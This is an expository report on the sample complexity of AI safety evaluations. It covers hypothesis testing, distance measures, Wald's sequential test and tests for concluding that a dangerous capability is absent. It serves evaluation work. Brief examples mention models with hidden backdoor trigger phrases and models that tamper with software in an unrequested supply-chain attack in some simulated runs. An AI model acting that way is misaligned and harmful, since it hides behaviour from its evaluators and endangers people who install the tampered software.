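# How many evaluation queries it takes to tell safe AI models from unsafe ones

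## How the testing problem is set up

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a limited number of inputs, scores the answers, and draws a conclusion about how the model behaves in general. Developers rely on such tests in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The conclusion covers every answer the model might give, but the evaluator sees only a few hundred or a few thousand of them. Statisticians call this kind of inference hypothesis testing and have worked on it for more than a century. With their theory, one can calculate the fewest queries any evaluator would need to tell safe models from unsafe ones at a given reliability. The calculation first requires deciding what counts as a model, what "safe" means, and how often the evaluator may be wrong.

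### Models, judges and failure rates

Here, a model is a rule that assigns each input a probability distribution over answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input is the special case where one answer has all the probability. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, uses the input and the answer to return "pass" or "fail". A query is one input together with its scored answer, and $n$ is the number of queries. The transcript is the full record of the queries, and it is the only information the evaluator has.

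Inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the requests that reach a chat service in a given month. The failure rate $p$ is the probability that an input drawn from this distribution produces an answer that the judge fails. It reflects both the draw of the input and the model's own randomness. A model with $p = 0.01$ might fail every time on one input in a hundred, or one time in a hundred on every input. If the evaluator draws a fresh input for each query, the passes and fails in both cases are distributed like repeated tosses of a coin that lands on "fail" with probability $p$, which is why so much of the theory is about biased coins.

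A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of queries it was measured on. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a system that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly. We can predict a similar score on further questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from standard sets. The rate also depends on the setup in which the model is tested. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities, then 71% on a single attempt after other researchers gave it better supporting software. This report counts those two setups as different models.

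*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a recent formal version of this setup. A task consists of a distribution over inputs and a judge, and running a model on it many times yields a distribution of scores. A capability is any quantity that depends only on those score distributions across a whole family of tasks, such as the list of failure rates on every task or the highest of those rates. An evaluation protocol consists of a rule for selecting the $n$ inputs and a rule for turning the transcript into an estimate. The selection rule may use earlier answers and may pick inputs from outside the target tasks. The protocol succeeds if, for every model in some class of possible models, the estimate lies within a chosen accuracy of the truth with probability at least $1 - \eta$. The evaluator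 cannot retrain the model or look inside it, but knows the whole task family in advance. This last assumption is generous to the evaluator, and Wu and colleagues leave the case where it fails to future work.

### Why a gap has to separate the classes

A model class is a set of possible models that share a property. No finite test can reliably separate the two most obvious classes, safe models with $p$ at most 1% and unsafe models with $p$ above 1%. An unsafe model may have a failure rate of 1.01%, and its transcripts then look almost exactly like those of a model at 1%. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018) derives a bound which implies that any test that uses a million independent queries to tell 1% from 1.01% errs on at least one of the two models with probability 15% or more. More queries would separate that pair, but there is always a closer one. If a model's failure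 rate is exactly 1%, no number of queries will settle which class it belongs to.

The remedy is to leave a gap between the safe and unsafe classes. The safe class contains models with a failure rate of at most $p_0$, the unsafe class contains those with a rate of at least $p_0 + \Delta$, and the evaluator accepts either answer for a model in between. *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2023), a draft monograph, sets up the general problem in the same way. A property is a set of distributions, and the test must accept any distribution in the set and reject any that is more than a stated distance from it. Canonne warns that tolerant testing, which also requires the test to accept distributions close to the property, typically takes far more samples.

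The evaluator chooses $\Delta$ by deciding how much extra risk to overlook, and the number of queries needed depends heavily on that choice. One can also start from a fixed budget of queries and find the smallest gap it can resolve, which probably suits an evaluator whose budget is set first. *Minimax Euclidean Separation Rates for Testing Convex Hypotheses in Rd* (Blanchard, Carpentier and Gutzeit, 2017) takes this second approach to a related problem about averages.

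### Two kinds of error and two kinds of guarantee

A test can classify a safe model as unsafe (a false alarm, or type I error in statistics) or an unsafe model as safe (a miss, or type II error). The two errors are rarely equally harmful, because a false alarm delays a product and a miss allows an unsafe model to be released.

There are two ways to limit these errors. A worst-case guarantee keeps both probabilities within $\eta$ for every model in the two classes. A prior-averaged guarantee starts from a probability, set before any testing, that the model is safe, and limits the average error. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows by example how far apart the two can be. In a numerical version of its example, safe models never fail, unsafe models fail at a rate of 1%, and one model in a thousand is unsafe. An evaluator who answers "safe"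 without running any queries is wrong once in a thousand times. Reducing the average error to one in ten thousand takes 230 queries. If instead one model in a thousand is safe, it takes 917.

With the smaller number, 230 queries, an unsafe model still has a 10% chance of showing no failure. The average error is low only because unsafe models are assumed to be rare, and nobody knows how rare they are among new AI systems. Rogers notes that averaging over possibilities requires a distribution over them, which is usually unavailable. The worst-case guarantee is therefore the standard one here, and sample complexity means the smallest number of queries $n$ for which some test has error probability at most $\eta$ for every model in the classes.

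Averages remain useful for proofs because the worst-case error is at least as large as the average error under any prior. If the average error must be large for some convenient choice of prior, the worst-case error must be at least that large.

Reliability itself is fairly cheap. Canonne proves that a test with error probability $1/3$ becomes a test with error probability $\eta$ if the evaluator repeats it on $18\ln(1/\eta)$ fresh batches of queries, rounded up, and takes the majority answer. For $\eta = 0.01$ that makes 83 batches, and a further tenfold cut in $\eta$ adds about 41 more. (The constant 18 is crude, and a test designed for the smaller $\eta$ from the start usually needs less.)

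### Verdict, identification and estimation

The number of queries needed depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The university notes *Lecture 11*, on learning and testing probability distributions, distinguish between learning a whole distribution, learning one number about it, and learning one bit about it. Deciding whether a model is safe or unsafe is a one-bit task. Estimating $p$ to within a given error is a one-number task, and ordinary benchmark scores are estimates of this kind. *Cer-Eval* (2025), a preprint on evaluating language models, works out how many test points a certified confidence interval requires and describes a method that uses 20% to 40% fewer with a 95% guarantee.

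A third task is identification, in which the evaluator must determine which of $K$ candidate models is under test. For example, the evaluator might know that a developer trained a hidden trigger phrase into the model and have a list of $K$ possible phrases. If each candidate is known to be safe or unsafe, identifying the model also establishes whether it is safe. But establishing that a model is unsafe doesn't necessarily identify it, because an evaluator can be sure that a model has a trigger without knowing which one.

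An estimate of a model's failure rate also gives a verdict on whether the model is safe. Wu and colleagues argue that if the safe model fails at 1% and the unsafe one at 5%, an estimate that is off by less than two percentage points falls on the correct side of 3%. A verdict therefore never needs more queries than an estimate accurate to just under $\Delta/2$, half the gap between the two rates. Whether it needs fewer depends on where the two rates lie. According to *Lecture 11*, telling a fair coin from one with bias $1/2 + \Delta$ takes on the order of $\ln(1/\eta)/\Delta^2$ tosses, the same order as estimating the bias. Telling a coin that never lands on "fail" from one that does so with probability $\Delta$ takes only about $\ln(1/\eta)/\Delta$. For $\Delta = 0.01$, ignoring constants and the logarithm, that is 10,000 tosses in the first case and 100 in the second. Safety tests are often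 closer to the second case because the hoped-for failure rate is near zero, so the query count for an estimate can overstate the number needed for a verdict.

### Three measures of how different two models look

All the bounds depend on some measure of how much a transcript can reveal. Three measures are used most, and an example with two biased coins shows what each is for. One coin represents the safe model, which fails with probability 0.1, and the other represents the unsafe model, which fails with probability 0.2.

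Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For one query the event is "fail", and the distance is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$. It translates directly into errors, since for any test

$$\text{false-alarm probability} + \text{miss probability} \ge 1 - \text{total variation distance},$$

and the best test achieves equality. Here the best test on one query answers "unsafe" after a fail. Its false-alarm probability is 0.1 and its miss probability 0.8, which add up to 0.9. *Lecture 11* describes the same fact as a guessing game. If a fair coin toss decides which model answers, the best guesser wins with probability $1/2$ plus half the distance, or 55%.

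With ten independent queries, the total variation distance between the two transcripts rises to 0.36. The best rule is then to answer "unsafe" after two or more fails, which gives a false-alarm probability of 0.26 and a miss probability of 0.38. The distance does not grow in proportion to the number of queries, and there is no simple formula for its growth, so it is awkward to calculate for long transcripts.

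Total variation distance also determines exactly how far apart the two classes must be. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in a preprint, restate a criterion from the statistician Lucien Le Cam. A test can flag unsafe models more often than safe ones by more than a given margin exactly when the total variation distance between the two classes exceeds that margin, where each class includes all weighted mixtures of its models. The criterion has a technical condition, which pass/fail transcripts of fixed length always meet because there are only finitely many of them. For "at most 1%" against "above 1%", the distance is zero at every $n$, so no test improves on random guessing in the worst case.

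KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions. It measures how much evidence one observation carries, on average, against the wrong one. If the safe model is the true one,

$$0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} \approx 0.037.$$

If the unsafe model is the true one, the value is $0.2\ln 2 + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.9) \approx 0.044$. The two values differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Its advantage is that it adds up over independent queries. If the safe model is the true one, ten queries total 0.37 and a thousand total 37. Pinsker's inequality connects KL divergence to errors, since it states that total variation is never more than the square root of half the KL divergence. For ten queries this gives an upper bound of 0.43, compared with the true value of 0.36. The bound is somewhat loose,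 but it takes one line to calculate for any $n$.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a transcript reduces uncertainty about which candidate is being tested. It needs a prior, so let both models be equally likely. The overall chance of a fail is then 0.15, and the mutual information is the average of the KL divergences from each model to that blend:

$$\tfrac12(0.0109) + \tfrac12(0.0090) \approx 0.010.$$

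The evaluator began with an uncertainty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so one query removes about a seventieth of it. Pensia and colleagues suggest dividing the starting uncertainty by the information per query as a loose way to interpret sample complexity. Fano's inequality is the rigorous form of this argument. The result of about seventy is not the number of queries to run, because later queries partly repeat what earlier ones revealed, and the uncertainty shrinks without reaching zero. Mutual information adds little to the other measures when there are two candidates and is mainly useful when there are many.

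### What a lower bound does and does not establish

A lower bound on $n$ applies to every possible test. If the bound is 500, no way of scoring the transcript, even with unlimited computing power, can keep both errors within $\eta$ for all the models in the classes using fewer than 500 queries. To show that 500 queries are enough, someone has to produce a test that stays within those error limits.

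The usual proof picks a few models from each class whose transcripts are hard to tell apart. A test that works for the whole classes must also work for those few, so it needs at least as many queries as they require. But the proof doesn't show that the model being evaluated resembles them. If a model fails half the time, a handful of queries will reveal it, even if the test allows for thousands. Canonne describes a procedure that uses this by looking for large gaps first and halving the gap size each round, so the number of queries needed for a grossly unsafe model depends mainly on how unsafe it is.

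Structure in how a model fails can help even more. Wu and colleagues prove a severe impossibility result for a broad class of programs, but they also identify a narrower class where the difficulty disappears. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits, and that a faulty model fails exactly when some fixed selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Any such model fails on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random queries miss the fault with probability $1/1024$. An evaluator with good reason to expect this sort of pattern may need far fewer queries than the general bound suggests, but that reason has to come from outside the transcript.

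## Telling two failure rates apart

In the simplest version of the problem, the evaluator knows that the model under test is either a safe one that fails at rate $p_0$ or an unsafe one that fails at rate $p_1 = p_0 + \Delta$, and knows both rates. Nobody testing a real system knows this much, but the number of queries needed to tell one such pair apart is a lower bound on the number needed for the harder problems with whole classes of models.

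### The smallest error any test can have

Let a fair coin decide which of the two models answers, and write $P_0(t)$ and $P_1(t)$ for the probabilities that the safe and the unsafe model produce the transcript $t$. A test attaches a verdict to every possible transcript. If it attaches "unsafe" to $t$, it errs whenever the safe model produced $t$, which adds $\tfrac12 P_0(t)$ to the average error. If it attaches "safe", it adds $\tfrac12 P_1(t)$. The best test picks the smaller of the two every time, and the overlap that remains is one minus the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of transcripts:

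$$\text{least average error} = \tfrac12\sum_t \min\bigl(P_0(t),P_1(t)\bigr) = \tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}).$$

This is Le Cam's two-point bound. The preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives it in much the same way. The larger of the two error probabilities is at least their average, so a test that keeps both within $\eta$ needs a total variation distance of at least $1 - 2\eta$, which is 0.9 for $\eta = 0.05$.

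Suppose that safe models never fail and unsafe ones fail on one input in a thousand. The only transcript both models can produce is the one with no failures. The unsafe model produces it with probability $0.999^n$ over $n$ queries, so the total variation distance is $1 - 0.999^n$ and the least average error any test can achieve is $0.999^n/2$. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes 2,302 queries.

The obvious test answers "unsafe" if it sees any failure at all. It never raises a false alarm, and it misses an unsafe model with probability $0.999^n$, which drops below 0.05 at 2,995 queries. (Strictly speaking, one can shave off a little more. A test that answers "unsafe" to one clean transcript in twenty, chosen at random, uses up its allowance of false alarms and gets by with 2,943 queries. It's hard to imagine an evaluator doing this.)

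In general, the obvious test needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{p}$$

queries to catch a model with failure rate $p$. At $\eta = 0.05$ the logarithm is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three: to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, run three thousand queries and see no failures. At $\eta = 0.01$ the count rises to 4,603.

Srivastava gives 2,996 for the same case and states the theorem as a requirement, but the proof only shows that this many queries are enough. It replaces $(1-p)^n$ with the slightly larger $e^{-np}$ and finds the $n$ at which $e^{-np}$ falls to $\eta$. At that $n$, $(1-p)^n$ is already below $\eta$. The difference is a single query at one failure in a thousand and only becomes noticeable at high failure rates. For $p = 0.5$, the formula gives six queries, although five are enough.

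The assumption that safe models never fail matters much more than this. Real models that everyone would call safe probably fail now and then, and a test that tolerates no failures will flag some of them. With 2,995 queries, a model that fails once in 10,000 inputs gets flagged 26% of the time. To keep false alarms below 5% with that many queries, safe models would have to fail less than once in about 58,000 inputs. The evaluator can fix this by tolerating a few failures, but this takes more queries. Telling a model that fails once in 10,000 inputs from one that fails once in 1,000 takes about 6,300 queries, if the evaluator calls a model unsafe when it fails three or more times.

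### Counting queries with the Hellinger distance

If the safe model fails on 0.1% of queries and the unsafe one on 0.2%, every transcript is possible under both models, so we have to bound the total variation distance between their transcript distributions.

The easiest way is to start with a single query, where the distance is 0.001. Srivastava proves that the overlap after $n$ queries is at least $(1-0.001)^n$. In the proof, the two models run side by side, with their randomness linked so that they agree as often as possible. They then disagree on a given query with probability 0.001, and agree on all $n$ with probability $0.999^n$. This again gives 2,302 queries, the same as when safe models never fail, because the single-query distance is 0.001 whether the failure rates are 0 and 0.1% or 0.1% and 0.2%.

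Pinsker's inequality gives a better bound because it uses the KL divergence, which does depend on where the rates lie. It puts the minimum at 5,271 queries. But the bound never exceeds $2/\mathrm{KL}$ queries, however small $\eta$ is, even though a test that errs once in a billion must surely need more queries than one that errs once in twenty.

The Hellinger distance avoids both problems. For one pass-or-fail query its square is

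$$h^2 = 1 - \sqrt{p_0p_1} - \sqrt{(1-p_0)(1-p_1)},$$

which is 0 if the rates are equal and 1 if one model always passes and the other always fails. The quantity $1 - h^2$ measures how much the two models overlap. For $n$ independent queries one simply raises it to the power $n$, since the square root of a product is the product of the square roots. It also brackets the overlap that determines the error:

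$$\tfrac12(1-h^2)^{2n} \;\le\; \sum_t\min\bigl(P_0(t),P_1(t)\bigr) \;\le\; (1-h^2)^n.$$

The right-hand side holds because the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. The left-hand side follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Solving for $n$ shows that a test needs at least about $\ln(1/4\eta)/(2h^2)$ queries, and that $\ln(1/\eta)/h^2$ are enough. Up to a constant factor, then, the sample complexity is

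$$n \sim \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{h^2}.$$

Pensia and colleagues trace the first explicit statement of this result to 2002 and suspect that people knew it earlier. The result holds as long as one query isn't nearly enough to tell the two rates apart ($h^2$ at most 1/8) and $\eta$ is reasonably small.

For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, $h^2$ is about 0.000086, and the bracket runs from 9,367 to 34,870 queries. By direct calculation, the best fixed-length test needs about 15,700 queries, and the verdict is "unsafe" if there are 23 or more failures. The Hellinger formula shows how the number of queries changes with the rates, but the bracket is wide, so an evaluator deciding how many queries to run should do the direct calculation.

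### When one error matters more than the other

An evaluator might accept a false alarm in one test out of twenty but want to miss an unsafe model only once in a million. We write $\eta_0$ for the limit on false alarms and $\eta_1$ for the limit on misses. The number of queries needed is at least on the order of $\ln(1/\max(\eta_0,\eta_1))/h^2$, the number required to hold both error rates to the larger limit, and at most on the order of $\ln(1/\min(\eta_0,\eta_1))/h^2$, which is enough to hold both to the smaller one.

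Often this is all one needs to know. If the limits are 5% and 1%, the two logarithms are 3.0 and 4.6. The logarithms differ by at most a factor of two as long as the smaller limit is at least the square of the larger. For limits of 5% and one in a million, they differ by a factor of 4.6, and the Hellinger distance doesn't determine which end of the range is right because it is symmetric in the two models.

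Which end of the range applies depends on which error has the strict limit. Suppose again that safe models never fail and unsafe ones fail on 0.1% of queries. Limiting false alarms to one in a million requires no extra queries, because a test that flags a model only after it fails never flags a safe one. The count stays at 2,995 if misses are limited to 5%, but rises to 13,809 if they are limited to one in a million.

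Pensia and colleagues found a formula that captures this asymmetry, and it is correct up to constant factors for any two limits of at most 1/8. The squared Hellinger distance gives both models an exponent of one half. They shift the exponents and use

$$\mathcal{H} = 1 - \sum_x P_{\text{lenient}}(x)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{strict}}(x)^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{2\ln(1/\pi)},$$

where $x$ runs over "pass" and "fail", $P_{\text{strict}}$ belongs to the model on which errors must be rare, $P_{\text{lenient}}$ belongs to the other, and $\pi$ is the strict limit divided by the sum of the two limits. If the lenient limit is somewhere between 1% and 1/8, the number of queries is of order $1/\mathcal{H}$. If it is smaller, they divide the queries into batches, each with looser limits, and prove that a majority vote over the batches is close to the best one can do.

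Pensia and colleagues' lower bound is the starting uncertainty divided by the information per query, and it follows easily from Fano's inequality. It is harder to prove that an actual test matches this bound. The count $1/\mathcal{H}$ comes from such a test but has a very different form. They show that the two agree up to a constant for every pair of distributions.

The constants matter, however. In the example above, $1/\mathcal{H}$ is about 1,030 queries for the strict limit on false alarms and about 31,200 for the strict limit on misses, while the true numbers are 2,995 and 13,809. The estimates correctly show which limit needs more queries and are roughly the right size, but they are not precise enough for budgeting.

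### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

So far the evaluator has fixed $n$ in advance. The evaluator could instead look at the answers as they come in and stop once they are clear enough. The number of queries is then random, so the relevant measure is its expected value, which may depend on which model is running.

Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound for tests of this kind. The test may use any stopping rule that depends only on answers already seen. They include a full four-step proof for completeness and point to closely related inequalities in earlier work on bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of several slot machines.

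1. Take the log-likelihood ratio of the whole transcript, safe model against unsafe. The stopping rule is the same function of the answers whichever model is running, so it cancels from the ratio. What remains is a sum with one term per query.
2. The expected value of that sum, when the safe model is running, is by definition the KL divergence between the two models' transcripts.
3. Wald's identity, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, states that the expected value of a sum that stops at a random time is the expected number of terms times the expected value of one term. The KL divergence between transcripts is therefore $\mathbb{E}_0[n]\cdot\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)$, where $\mathbb{E}_0[n]$ is the expected number of queries when the model is safe and $P_0$ and $P_1$ now refer to a single query.
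4. The verdict is a function of the transcript, and processing data can never increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality). So the verdicts can't differ by more than the transcripts do. But a good test answers "safe" with probability at least $1-\eta$ for the safe model and at most $\eta$ for the unsafe one, which means that its verdicts differ by at least the KL divergence between two coins with those probabilities.

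Together these steps give

$$\mathbb{E}_0[n]\cdot\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)\;\ge\;\mathrm{kl}(1-\eta,\eta) = (1-2\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},$$

where the small "kl" stands for the divergence between the two coins. The same inequality holds with the two models swapped. At $\eta = 0.05$ the right-hand side is 2.65, so one can read the bound as saying that a verdict at this reliability takes 2.65 units of evidence, and divide by the evidence in one query.

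For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, one query to the safer model provides 0.000307 units of evidence on average, so any test of that model needs at least 8,622 queries on average. A query to the less safe model provides a little more evidence, which lowers the minimum to about 6,850. Both minimums are well below the 15,700 queries that the best fixed-length test needs. This bound keeps growing as $\eta$ shrinks, unlike the one from Pinsker's inequality.

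### Wald's sequential test

The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald developed during the Second World War, nearly reaches these floors. The evaluator keeps a running total that starts at zero, adding $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ for each failure and subtracting $\ln\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_1}$ for each pass. The evaluator stops and declares the model unsafe once the total reaches $\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$, or safe once it falls to $-\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$.

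With $\eta = 0.05$, the two limits are $\pm\ln 19$, or about $\pm 2.94$. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, a failure adds 0.69 and a pass subtracts 0.001. If a model never fails, the test ends with "safe" after 2,941 queries. Each failure delays that result by about 690 queries, and five failures within the first 500 queries would end the test with "unsafe".

The limits keep false alarms rare because any transcript that takes the total up to $\ln 19$ is at least 19 times as probable under the unsafe model as under the safe one. Adding up the probabilities of all such transcripts shows that the probability of a false alarm is at most one nineteenth of the probability of a correct "unsafe" verdict, and therefore at most 5.3%. The same reasoning applies to misses. An evaluator who needs a maximum of 5% can use $\ln 20$ instead.

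In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer queries on average for either model. The guarantee doesn't extend to models with failure rates in between. The test runs longest, on average, for a model that fails at about 0.144%, where the effects of failures and passes on the total cancel out on average. For that model, the test takes an average of about 12,500 queries or slightly more. A single test can run much longer, so evaluators usually cap the number of queries, which changes the error probabilities.

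How many queries a sequential test saves depends on the two failure rates. If safe models never fail, the test saves almost none on a safe model, because the evaluator still has to run nearly all 2,995 queries. It saves more on unsafe models: an evaluator who stops at the first failure needs about 950 queries on average to catch a model that fails once in a thousand.

### Why the same gap can cost 3,000 queries or 2.7 million

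The examples so far share a gap of 0.1 percentage points. The table adds a third pair with the same gap, centred on 50%, and keeps $\eta$ at 0.05.

| Failure rates | Queries in a fixed-length test | Floor on expected queries, safer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,649 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 15,700 | 8,622 |
| 49.95% and 50.05% | about 2.7 million | about 1.3 million |

The differences come from chance variation in the number of failures. In $n$ queries to a model with failure rate $p$, the number of failures has an average of $np$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The averages for the two models are $n\Delta$ apart. To keep both errors at 5%, that distance has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which gives

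$$n \approx \frac{10.8\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Near 50%, $p(1-p)$ is about a quarter, so the number of queries needed is $2.7/\Delta^2$. Halving the gap quadruples that number. Wu and colleagues get the same scaling for sequential tests by showing that the KL divergence between two rates is at most $\Delta^2/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the second rate. For rates placed evenly around 50%, each query provides at most about $5.3\,\Delta^2$ units of evidence, so the number of queries must grow as $1/\Delta^2$ under any stopping rule.

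If the failure rates are about as small as the gap, $p(1-p)$ is roughly $\Delta$, so one factor of $\Delta$ cancels and the number of queries needed is of order $1/\Delta$. If the safe model never fails, a single failure shows that the model being tested is unsafe. An unsafe model with failure rate $p$ takes about $1/p$ queries on average to produce one. The gap $\Delta$ then equals $p$, so halving it only doubles the number of queries.

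Rates near 50% take more queries to tell apart, so it is harder to detect a slight improvement in a model that succeeds on half of its tasks. Detecting a change of one percentage point near 50% takes about 27,000 queries, even if the evaluator knows the old and new rates exactly.

### Concluding that a dangerous capability is absent

Many safety claims have the form "the model can't do this". A single success disproves such a claim, but failed attempts, however many, can only show that the model's success rate is below some threshold.

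*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. It starts by assuming that the capability is present at or above the threshold rate, and the evaluator has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Ordinary significance tests start by assuming there is no effect, so a test that is too small tends to miss a real effect and give a reassuring result. Reversing the assumption removes the incentive to run small tests, because evaluators can no longer use them to conclude that the capability is absent.

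Suppose an exact version of this test uses a threshold of 1% and counts each display of the capability as a failure. The evaluator may conclude that the failure rate is below 1% if a model with a rate of exactly 1% would produce as few failures as observed, or fewer, at most 5% of the time. That requires 299 trials with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two.

The larger tests are there for models that are safe but not perfect. Statisticians call the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it should reach its power. For a model with a true rate of 0.1%, well below the threshold, the test with 299 trials concludes that the capability is absent only 74% of the time. With 473 trials the figure is 92%, and with 628 it is 97%. (The evaluator has to pick one of the three in advance. Moving on to 473 trials because a failure turned up among the first 299 gives a model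 at the threshold a second chance to pass.)

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also apply Wald's test and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. This roughly matches the example of 0.1% and 0.2%, where the floor for a safe model is 45% below the fixed-length count. The saving presumably requires comparing the threshold with a low rate above zero because, as explained earlier, comparing it with a rate of exactly zero saves almost no trials. They also include corrections for testing several capabilities at once.

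Their most consequential claim, based on applying the method to published data, is that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract doesn't name the evaluations or give their trial counts, so it's hard to judge how far short they fell. But an evaluation can easily be too small. Fifty trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above 5.8%. If the policy claim implies a threshold of 1%, a model at that threshold would pass all fifty trials 61% of the time.

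A theorem in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a preprint, applies the same arithmetic in reverse. Assuming the trials are approximately independent, it shows that a fixed number of trials sets a minimum harm rate, below which a result of zero harm is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. With 500 trials and $\eta = 0.05$, the rule of three puts that minimum at about 0.6%. A model that harms someone in one conversation out of a thousand would get through 500 trials without a failure 61% of the time. Better prompts help only if they raise the rate at which the model fails.

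*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), also a preprint, gives similar advice for studies that compare people working with and without an AI system to see whether it helps them cause harm. It recommends choosing a sample size that can detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, with at least 95% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. In the terms used here, that means fixing $\Delta$ first and setting $\eta = 0.05$ for both errors. It recommends high power because overlooking a model that helps a malicious actor past a catastrophic threshold does more harm than a false alarm. Many studies in other fields use 80% power, and raising it to 95% takes roughly 70% more participants.

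The preprint also warns against reporting "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a study that is too small can miss a real difference. It recommends equivalence tests instead, which require rejecting both the hypothesis that the effect is above an upper bound and the hypothesis that it is below a lower bound. Only the upper bound matters for a safety verdict, so the procedure reduces to the one-sided test described above.

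### Tests with only a few runs

Some evaluations consist of a few long runs. On a cyber range, for example, the model has to break into a simulated company network step by step, and a single run may take hours. Suppose one checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) completes the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint does so in 6 of 10. The observed success rate has doubled.

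The usual check for such small numbers is Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability that randomly dividing the twenty runs, nine of them successes, into two groups of ten would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6. That probability is 37%, so the result does not separate the two checkpoints. If the scores had been 3 and 8 out of 10, the probability would still have been 7%, and with 3 and 9 it would have been 2%. The result doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally capable, however. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs each would usually fail to reveal the difference. Keeping both the false-positive and false-negative rates at 5% would require about 57 runs of each checkpoint.

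Larger differences at lower rates need fewer runs, provided that the evaluator knows the rates. Take two models that carry out a supply-chain attack nobody asked for, tampering with software that others will install, in 29.2% and 6.3% of simulated runs. The evaluator has an unlabelled model and must work out which of the two it is. If it is the one that attacks more often, each run provides 0.249 units of evidence on average, and dividing 2.65 by this gives a minimum of about 11 runs on average. If it is the other one, the minimum is about 16.

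At these rates, each attack adds 1.53 to the running total in Wald's test, and each clean run subtracts 0.28. Two attacks in the first two runs are enough to conclude that the model has the higher failure rate, and eleven clean runs in a row are enough to conclude that it has the lower one. The steps are so large that the total tends to overshoot its limits, so the expected number of runs will be somewhat above the lower bound.

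The figure of 11 applies only when both rates have already been measured. If neither rate is known and the evaluator only wants to show that one model attacks more often than the other, a fixed-length comparison with both errors at 5% takes about 58 runs of each model. All of these counts also depend on the runs being independent, which is doubtful if every run uses the same range and instructions.

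## Separating whole classes when a failure could be anywhere

In the two-model problem, the evaluator knows exactly how the unsafe model behaves. In practice, a model may misbehave on some inputs, but nobody knows which, so the unsafe class contains a model for every place the failure could be. An unsafe model's hidden failure region is the set of inputs on which it differs from a safe model.

Suppose a deterministic model accepts 1,000 possible prompts. The safe version passes all of them, and each unsafe version fails on exactly one. An evaluator who knows which prompt to try can tell an unsafe version from the safe one with one query. Comparing the safe version with any single unsafe one therefore gives a lower bound of one query, which is correct but too weak to be useful. A better bound has to account for the evaluator not knowing which prompt to try.

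### Averaging over the unsafe class

Le Cam's mixture method does this by drawing the unsafe model at random. Give each unsafe model $f$ a weight $w(f)$, with the weights adding up to one, and let $P_f(t)$ be the probability that $f$ produces the transcript $t$. The randomly drawn model then produces $t$ with probability

$$\bar P_1(t) = \sum_f w(f)\,P_f(t).$$

A test's worst miss probability over the class is at least its average miss probability, and that average is simply the probability of missing the randomly drawn model. The inequality for two models therefore still holds with the mixture in place of the unsafe model:

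$$\text{false-alarm probability} + \text{worst miss probability} \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, \bar P_1).$$

In the example, let each unsafe model have weight 1/1000, and let the evaluator try $n$ different prompts. The safe model always produces a transcript with no failures. The mixture of unsafe models produces one with probability $1 - n/1000$, so the total variation distance is $n/1000$. Keeping both errors within 5% requires a distance of at least 0.9, so the evaluator needs at least 900 queries, and 950 are enough.

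Any choice of weights gives a valid bound, but some bounds are too weak to be useful. For example, putting all the weight on the first prompt gives a bound of only one query. Equal weights work well here because every set of $n$ prompts is then equally likely to contain the fault.

### Yao's principle

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator fixed the prompts in advance. An evaluator might instead pick them at random, or choose each one based on earlier answers. Yao's principle extends the bound to tests that use randomness.

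A randomised test can toss all its coins before it starts, and from then on it is a deterministic test. Its average error over the weighted models is therefore an average over deterministic tests, and can't be lower than the error of the best one. Its worst error is at least as large as its average error. So

$$\text{worst error of any randomised test} \;\ge\; \text{least average error of any deterministic test},$$

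whatever weights we choose for the average. To prove a bound for every test, it is enough to find one random way of drawing the model that defeats every deterministic test, even if the test's designer knows how the draw works.

If the safe model never fails, every query in a deterministic test of it returns "pass", so the test always uses the same queries in the same order. Even an adaptive test can't adapt until the first failure. The minimum of 900 queries therefore holds for adaptive and randomised tests as well.

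### A block of failures that a tiny program can produce

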